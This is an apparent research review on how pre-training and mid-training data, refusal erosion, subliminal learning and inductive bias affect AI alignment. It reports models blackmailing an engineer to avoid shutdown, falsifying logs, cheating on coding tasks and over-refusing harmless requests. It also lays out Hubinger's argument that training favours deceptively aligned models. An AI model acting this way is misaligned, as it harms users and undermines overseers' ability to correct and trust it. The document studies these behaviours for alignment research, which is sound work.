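| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
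|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned documents in mid-training | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned documents in the final stage | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned documents in mid-training | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned documents in the final stage | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

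### Adding text worked better than removing it

Aligned documents had a large effect on the base models, including on the held-out questions. Misaligned documents spread throughout training had a small effect, which disappeared on the held-out questions.

Random guessing would give 50 per cent on these questions, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is weak evidence that it had any tendency. It also had the strongest bias towards one answer position, and averaging over both answer orders moves such a model's score towards 50. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is therefore hard to interpret. The models trained on misaligned text late chose the misaligned action well over half the time, which is clearer evidence that such text can do harm.

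Removing text about AI reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 45 to 31 per cent, a much smaller drop than adding aligned documents produced. Removing hostile descriptions of AI may account for only part of this drop, because the keyword list also removed a lot of neutral text. Many of its most common triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning". When aligned documents were added, the base model chose the misaligned action 4 per cent of the time with filtering and 9 per cent without it. After post-training, the difference narrowed, with rates of 7 and 9 per cent.

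Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model knew little about such dilemmas. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, which gives a model an example to follow. Adding 1 per cent of new text is also much easier for developers than finding every troubling passage in a huge corpus.

### After identical post-training

The team then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation. This post-training reduced the gap between the models but did not eliminate it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, while the model given aligned documents throughout did so 9 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, the figures were 35 and 13 per cent.

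Post-training did not improve the model trained on aligned documents, and without the instruction the model did slightly worse than before. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about people misusing a model rather than deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21 against 34 per cent. One possible explanation is a 2025 finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who studied toxic text. Early training on undesirable material can give a model a clearer internal representation of it, which makes the behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But the models trained on misaligned documents late ended up worse than the unfiltered one, so early exposure would have to work differently from late exposure. The model trained on them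 throughout also began making far fewer misaligned choices early in mid-training, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this drop.

Chance could have affected the results, because the team could afford only one run of each model, at roughly $35,000. The error bars show variation across wordings of the questions, not across random seeds. Chance is less of a concern for the late-insertion results, since those models started from the same pre-trained checkpoint as the unfiltered model.

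Inserting the documents late also required only about a tenth as much synthetic text. In the base models, aligned documents had the strongest effect when they came last, which is unsurprising because the models were tested right after training on them. After post-training, the model trained on aligned documents only in the final stage still matched the one trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore try this method on an existing base model without repeating all of pre-training.

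The loss in capability was modest. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49 per cent for the unfiltered model to 45 per cent with aligned documents throughout, and to 47 per cent with late insertion. With documents throughout, the score on easy science questions fell from 85 to 74 per cent. However, the model that combined filtering with aligned documents scored 84 per cent on them and did worse in mathematics instead. At least some of these losses may therefore be variation between runs.

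The team also continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same, with no sign of "elasticity", a tendency to revert to behaviour learned in pre-training. But when the team fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them, including those trained on aligned documents, gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, a known effect called emergent misalignment.

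### What two-option questions can measure

The questions measure something related to alignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The models the team fine-tuned on harmful advice also scored worse.

But GPT-5.2's near-perfect scores also show how easy it is to tell the aligned option from the misaligned one. A model can do well by learning that AIs in such dilemmas pick the responsible-sounding answer. The aligned documents teach this about nearly the same dilemmas, and every model practised multiple-choice questions for a billion tokens during mid-training. The held-out questions are a better test, but the same model wrote them, in the same format and on similar themes. None of the tests shows what a model would do over a long task with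 real tools, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for such a test.

Two further results suggest that the effect is narrow. The aligned documents hardly changed the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. The team also added 881 million tokens of fiction about kind AIs in mid-training, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this worked much less well than the targeted documents. If models simply imitated the AIs they read about, this much fiction should have helped more. Tice and colleagues point out that much of a story is plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply the story's lesson to a high-stakes dilemma.

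Ordinary post-training can also produce similar scores. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned option 8 per cent of the time with the same instruction, although its developers had not used this method. The unfiltered model's 34 per cent may be due as much to weak post-training as to its earlier training data.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After pre-training, one version was trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

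On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps and far fewer misaligned choices overall. The difference shrank in tests that looked less like the documents. In five of seven tests based on chat or written scenarios, the aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects. The version with aligned documents was less likely to blackmail someone, while the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version with neither. In agentic tests, where a model might falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the averages did not differ significantly.

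These results are evidence against the simplest form of self-fulfilling misalignment, because a model that imitated the AIs described in its training data would have behaved worse after training on documents about misaligned ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more readily in later training. This would also help explain why the model trained with misaligned documents throughout did surprisingly well in the earlier experiment. Other methods might still produce a different result, since the amount of text may have been too small and the documents describe what an AI did without giving the model practice at doing it.

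### Removing, labelling or rewriting harmful text

Earlier attempts to make pre-training safer mostly dealt with harmful text in general rather than text about AI. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pre-training with control sequences, which let a model train on undesirable text while learning to distinguish it from the kind people want.

In their 2025 work on safety pre-training, Maini and colleagues filtered web text, rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones, added examples of refusals and moral education, and tagged harmful passages with a special token. Their SafeLM models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) well, but partly by refusing too much. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that SafeLM refused 33 per cent of harmless requests, while their own small models refused 14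 to 17 per cent. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own conversations, it refused only 17 per cent of harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often.

Removing text from the training data makes more sense for preventing dangerous knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that careful filtering can keep a model from learning chosen technical topics. A model will struggle to explain how to make a particular weapon if it has never read how, but it can still learn deception from the many stories about people even if it has never read about deceptive AIs. Tice and colleagues also see a case for filtering detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

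### Values from the first token

Minder and colleagues tried to give the assistant a character during pre-training. They had a language model write first-person reflections on about 10 per cent of the pre-training documents, judging each document against a written set of values, or constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half ordinary. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5 per cent of the training text. Each followed a marker that later also preceded the fine-tuned model's answers.

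The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, with the reflections included either throughout pre-training or only in its last stage. Models trained with reflections throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. They also ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while models with late reflections or none ranked learning and creativity highest. Late reflections worked at least as well as reflections throughout for resisting jailbreaks.

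This seems to contradict the experiments by Tice and colleagues, where late insertion worked. A plausible explanation is that their late documents closely matched the test, while the reflections never dealt with the dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used. Late text may be enough to teach a specific response, but broader changes in values may need more exposure. That would also fit OpenAI's result, though the three experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

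The advantage of early reflections in the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, so it may grow with scale. The evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only two model sizes, which also differed in the amount of training text. The advantage also depended on fine-tuning the model on answers written in the same voice as the reflections. With ordinary answers, most of the improvement did not appear. Minder and colleagues inferred the models' choices from the probabilities of the options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they could answer freely.

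How long such values last also varies. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent when trained instead on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage may be partly due to the amount of data, since the documents supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers about 0.2 million. It disappeared after the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 unrelated examples.

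### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic had a related problem with its commercial Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic steps in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mostly attributes this to a gap in safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chat. When a model had to use tools, it fell back on its expectations from pre-training and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

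Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This shows that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name "Claude", but it does not show where the bad behaviour came from.

The team also trained base models on new documents before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. A large set of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Fiction worked here, although it had largely failed for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are much more capable and its stories explain the characters' reasoning, but nobody has tested which difference matters. The improvement does not prove that science fiction caused the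 original problem, since good examples could help whatever the cause.

Giving reasons made a large difference in fine-tuning too. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions for Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of test that tempted it to misbehave:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
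| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| More data of this kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only explains what to do, so the training looks unlike the test. The model trained on this data also did best in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19 per cent when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

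The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the documents' effect. OpenAI's model had reinforcement learning only on reasoning tasks, which is a harder test of whether the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

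Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI researchers had more encouraging results in June. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered.

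These findings are compatible if some training data generalise well and most do not. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets on the same temptation tests, so the versions that scored best may do less well elsewhere. Their results include a failure of the kind Lindsey describes. Training directly on imitations of the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

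## Inherited differences that ordinary tests do not show

Two models can do equally well on every test a developer runs after fine-tuning and still respond differently to the next stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) produced such models in *Similar Models Learn Differently* by changing only about the last 1 per cent of pre-training.

### Six endings to the same pre-training

The researchers started from a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-1B, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind: ordinary web text, web text chosen by a different filter, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning,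 which included examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by the same preference optimisation for helpfulness.

After fine-tuning, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The web branch refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2 per cent. Preference optimisation then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points, to about 57 per cent, and the safety branch's by 24.0 points, to about 64 per cent.

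Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion:

erosion = refusal rate after fine-tuning − refusal rate after the next stage

The final refusal rates alone would not separate a model that started out refusing more from one that lost less. Here the safety branch started slightly lower, so its higher final rate comes entirely from smaller erosion. The same pattern appeared with other training methods, other data and a second model family:

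| Training after fine-tuning | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation, AI-scored answers | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Preference optimisation, human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, Countdown puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference optimisation, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct arithmetic. Both branches ended up solving about 59 per cent of the divisor problems, so better learning of the new task does not explain why the web branch lost more refusal. The Pythia comparison is less well controlled because its safety branch started about 5 points lower.

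The other four kinds of text gave less protection or none. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests. Text about how AI should behave had no consistent effect, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch was probably not just copying such phrases. Nobody knows the mechanism yet. Preference optimisation moved the parameters of the web and safety branches by almost exactly the same distance, so the explanation is not that it barely changed the safety branch.

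The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general benchmarks, and the two branches' outputs were about equally harmful according to a classifier. These results make it hard to call the safety branch safer. The experiment is better evidence that a hidden difference can exist than that this kind of text is worth adding.

### Whether the safety text has to come last

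Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by training two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text were therefore enough to remove the protection.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding safety material from the start or after 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. The material included rewritten harmful passages, examples of refusals and tags marking harmful text. With ordinary sampling, the base models first given this material at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. With a sampling method that used the tags to discard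 risky continuations, adding it from the start worked best.

These results are consistent with the order experiment, because all three schedules kept the safety material until the end of pre-training. They suggest that the best time to introduce this material depends on how developers will use the model, while Lu and colleagues' result is about what happens if other text follows it.

### Why the effect fades, and what that means for larger models

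The protection shrank when the same 500 million tokens came after more pre-training. It was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens (measured on a slightly different set of prompts), 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds.

One explanation is that the last window's share of all training matters. That share fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 and then to 0.0125 per cent. Lu and colleagues also shortened the window while keeping the 49-billion-token starting point. The protection was still clear when the window was 0.1 per cent of prior training, but it had almost gone at 0.01 per cent.

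A ceiling effect probably contributed too. After preference optimisation, the web branch of the 4-trillion-token model still refused about 85 per cent of harmful requests on average, so its refusal rate can have fallen by at most about 15 points. That is less than half the fall in its counterpart at 49 billion tokens, so there was less loss for the safety text to prevent.

If the effect depends on the unusual data's share of pre-training, half a billion unusual tokens at the end of a frontier model's pre-training should make little difference to later erosion. But developers often change the data on a much larger scale. Olmo 3's mid-training, for example, was 1.8 per cent as long as the pre-training before it, which would be a large enough share to matter. However, a single topic would usually fill only part of that, and the later training on long documents might remove the effect. The experiments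 cover only models with about 1 billion parameters, so they give a reason to test larger models for such differences but don't show how large the differences would be.

### Elasticity and the compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a more pessimistic theory, also based on the idea that a small dataset has little lasting influence beside a large one. It argues that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that further training easily pushes them back towards their pre-training behaviour.

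Their argument treats a language model as a compressor with limited capacity. It has to store a large pre-training dataset and a small alignment dataset as compactly as possible. If a little new data arrives, the compressor has to give something up, and the total length suffers least if it keeps what helps with the large dataset. Under the theorem's assumptions, the two losses of fit are related by

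loss of fit to alignment data ≈ (D_pre/D_align) × loss of fit to pre-training data

up to a constant factor, where D_pre and D_align are the sizes of the two datasets. With a trillion tokens of pre-training and a billion of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

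The theorem assumes that each dataset follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution and the model compresses all the data together. Real training happens in sequence, with the alignment data near the end. A theory based only on dataset sizes can't explain why moving the same safety text from first to last changed erosion by 15 points.

#### Two experiments on reversion

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved three successive checkpoints. They trained earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones, and also did the reverse, training later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones. The reverse direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weak evidence that models tend to return towards their pre-trained state, because the two directions used different answers.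 If the earlier checkpoints generated more predictable text, the reverse direction would give a lower loss even without such a tendency.

The second experiment is closer to what developers worry about. The team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pre-training behaviour. The team found a similar pattern when it used positive and negative film reviews instead.

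This rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). However, the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, and larger models may simply learn it from fewer examples. The TinyLlama trend could be partly due to the sharper minima that come with learning-rate decay.

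Training on unrelated material is a better test of whether models drift back by themselves, and the results are mixed. Tice and colleagues found no reversion after this training, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model lost its compassion for animals. The OLMo-2-1B results also go against the predicted trend, since the model pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens kept more of its tendency to refuse than the one pre-trained on 49 billion. Alignment training can clearly be fragile, but there is little evidence that it becomes more fragile with scale.

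### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can also inherit a tendency from another model whose outputs it trains on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an odd form of this, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
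2. Discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model, and it also appeared with code and written reasoning. Misaligned behaviour and capabilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though its accuracy remained far below the teacher's 97.6 per cent.

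### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core in a few lines. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. Let the matrix J record how much each output used for training changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small gradient step to match them changes the student's parameters by

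δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a sufficiently small step never takes the student further from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that lowered a loss, such as one that rewards naming owls, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

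Suppose a teacher and a student are copies of a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. The first sets the strength of the model's preference for owls, and the model's output on a number task is w₁ + 2w₂. Raising the teacher's w₁ to 0.1 makes its output 0.1, and the student is trained to match that output. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on half the squared error moves the student to w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0.02. If training continues, the student matches the output exactly at w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.04, with a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls. A student that started with w₂ = 0.1 would have an output of 0.2, and the same training would push its w₁ below zero.

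The theorem applies only when the teacher and student share a starting point and the changes are small, and it covers only one training step. Under the theorem, the effect can also be zero if the outputs don't reflect the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen taught a small image classifier to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only its outputs for handwritten digits. A simple fully connected student picked up about 41 per cent of the confusion, but convolutional students picked up almost none.

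In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning over many training steps. Their teacher learned to recognise digits but also had three outputs with no assigned meaning. The student trained only to imitate those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, against 10 per cent by chance. Its updates were nearly perpendicular to the direction that would have reduced its digit error fastest, but 78 per cent of them still reduced that error. When the researchers removed the small component of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student imitated the three outputs just as well.

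### What the numbers carry in a language model

Instructing a language model to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a student model trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. Removing the instruction's vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The preference also failed to transfer for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, whose vectors could not make the original model express it.

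The signal seems to be concentrated at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the transfer disappeared when they excluded those positions.

### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many directions it can use. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, and in 13 per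 cent when it did not. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent.

The claim about rank depended partly on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose the best learning rate for each rank and found that transfer fell almost steadily as the rank rose. With about 26,000 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3 per cent. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more distinct examples. Penalising large updates also strengthened transfer, perhaps because adopting the preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. Developers therefore can't assume that restricting fine-tuning in these ways will protect a student.

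### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Early experiments found transfer only between copies of one model. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls*, for example, did not pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, because only similar networks connect the same preference to the same odd pattern of numbers.

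Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this is too strict. They trained many small students on number lists and compared them with controls trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the typical increase in that animal's probability among those students:

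| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

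All of these shares were well above chance, but transfer between different models was usually slight. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues kept only those frequencies and drew the numbers at random, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36 per cent. A preference for certain numbers could plausibly have a similar meaning in two different models, a possibility the theorem does not cover.

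Transfer between different models was more common in on-policy distillation, where the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the researchers had screened the text for bears and related words. This is easier to explain, because the training signal still included the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left out those names in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. A developer who checks only the text would miss this kind of transfer, and would need to examine the teacher too.

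## What these results imply about the behaviour training selects

In both double descent and grokking, a model that already fits its training data goes on to reach a solution that works better on new data. Training must therefore favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Some researchers have looked for a single cause of both effects. Others have used them to predict what goals a future model will have, a prediction that needs much stronger evidence.

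### Attempts at a common explanation

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes a network as a set of patterns learned at different speeds. The network learns heuristics quickly, and these work on new data. Memorisation comes a little later and works only on the training set. A third kind of pattern is slow to learn but generalises well, and the network ends up relying on it over the others. When several patterns cover an example, the paper's model averages how well they generalise, unless the slow pattern is one of them, in which case the model uses only the slow pattern's generalisation.

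Suppose that heuristics and the slow pattern always generalise, and memorisation never does. Test accuracy then depends on how many examples each pattern can cover:

| Learned so far | Heuristics cover 60%, slow pattern 80% | Heuristics cover 2%, slow pattern 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | 60% | 2% |
| Heuristics and memorisation | 30% | 1% |
| All three | 86% | 100% |

The middle column shows double descent and the last shows grokking. Reproducing both shapes is not very impressive, because the model has an adjustable speed, starting time and ceiling for each pattern. But Davies and colleagues also predicted that if enlarging a network has much the same effect as training it for longer, grokking should also appear as networks grow. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97. As width increased, test loss fell, rose near the width at which the network could fit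 its training set, then dropped sharply. This confirmed the prediction, though only on one task.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the circuit-efficiency account of grokking to networks of different sizes. A larger network can memorise more examples, and it needs fewer examples before the generalising circuit becomes more efficient than the memorising one. For modular addition, that takes about 3,000 examples at a width of 64 and 4,000 at a width of 32.

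When there is little training data, a very small network still can't memorise all of it, so it has to learn part of the rule. A somewhat larger network can memorise everything and stops generalising. For an even larger network, the general rule is more efficient than memorising. Test accuracy should therefore rise, fall and rise again as network size increases. More data should remove the dip, while a harder rule should deepen it.

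Both predictions held in averages over 11 random seeds. With 2,600 examples, accuracy was zero at widths of 24 to 40. It dipped slightly with 3,000 examples and not at all with 4,000 or more. When the task changed from a + b to (a + b)², accuracy again dipped to zero, this time with 3,000 examples.

These experiments had no label noise, so the dip cannot have the same cause as the peak in linear regression, where the fit magnifies noise. Double descent may therefore be several effects that look alike, which would limit what any unified theory can explain.

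Huang and colleagues also mixed the addition problems with random facts that the network could only memorise. The network then had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition. They suggest that abilities may emerge late in language models for the same reason, since pre-training also mixes facts with general rules. But all their tasks were artificial, and for this experiment they reported only the best of three runs.

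De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose that networks fit their data quickly and then slowly compress it, discarding details of the input that do not affect the answer. They found that in two small transformers, the amount of information a hidden layer retained about the input began to fall at about the same time as test error, after roughly 5,000 steps for modular division and 100,000 for permutations.

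The match is weaker support than it seems. The researchers predicted nothing in advance, and their curves for grokking and double descent are nearly the same measurement, since one plots test accuracy and the other plots test error from the same run. The researchers suggest that training a network to compress could shorten the delay, and checking this would be a better test.

### Whether the curves need their own theory

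It is easy to find a quantity that tracks test performance in both double descent and grokking. As a parody, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* counts how many of a network's parameters are prime numbers after rounding. This count tracks test performance in a published example of each phenomenon, but increasing it would not improve a model.

The paper argues that these effects rarely matter in practice, so explaining them is worthwhile mainly when it tests or corrects a broader theory. By that standard, the work on pattern speeds and competing circuits was more worthwhile than the work on compression, because its predictions could have been wrong. But neither group tested its predictions beyond modular arithmetic.

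Wilson argues that a broader theory has existed for decades. One version gives each possible network h a weight P(h) before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

where n is the number of training examples. If simpler networks get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed network. Suppose a network trained on a million examples compresses to 10 kilobytes. With 95 per cent confidence, its true error is then at most 17 percentage points above its training error. At 1 megabyte the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

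Wilson explains the second descent by pointing out that the formula does not include the number of parameters, and that larger trained networks often compress better than smaller ones. He leaves grokking and scaling laws aside because few people think they contradict the theory.

The bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. Two models can satisfy it and still act differently in situations that training never covered, and arguments about a model's goals are mostly about such situations.

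### From double descent to inductive bias in large models

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger connected double descent to goals. He argued that inductive bias still matters as models and datasets grow, although some people expected enough data to overwhelm any initial preference. His reasoning was that every model beyond the interpolation threshold fits the training data, so any further improvement must come from inductive bias. If that bias is roughly towards simplicity, larger models can be simpler than smaller ones in the sense that matters.

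He worried about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. A search procedure is a compact way to handle many situations, so a bias towards simplicity might favour one even in a very large model.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah objected that he expected powerful systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data, so what happens past the interpolation threshold would not matter. Language models trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter are evidence for his view. Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave is short to describe but not smooth, and a penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. So if gradient descent favours smooth functions, that is no reason to expect it to produce compact search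 procedures.

Double descent is therefore poor evidence about language models, but Hubinger's conclusion doesn't depend on it. He also noted that inductive bias matters when a model has had little training. Even a large corpus always has some rare situations, and the data leave many possibilities open in those cases.

### Why simplicity might favour a deceptive model

In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argued that training would by default produce a deceptively aligned model. Such a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it expects this to help it reach that goal later. His argument from simplicity has five premises:

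1. Training eventually becomes so demanding that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well.
2. Three kinds of model can then do equally well. One has the developers' goal built in, one aims to find out what they want and do it, and one is deceptive. Their behaviour in training is identical, so inductive bias decides between them.
3. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in complexity only in their goals.
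4. An aligned model has to specify a complicated goal, or a reliable way of identifying it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and can work out the rest when needed.
5. Training favours models that are simple to specify over models that need little computation. This matters because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning each time it acts.

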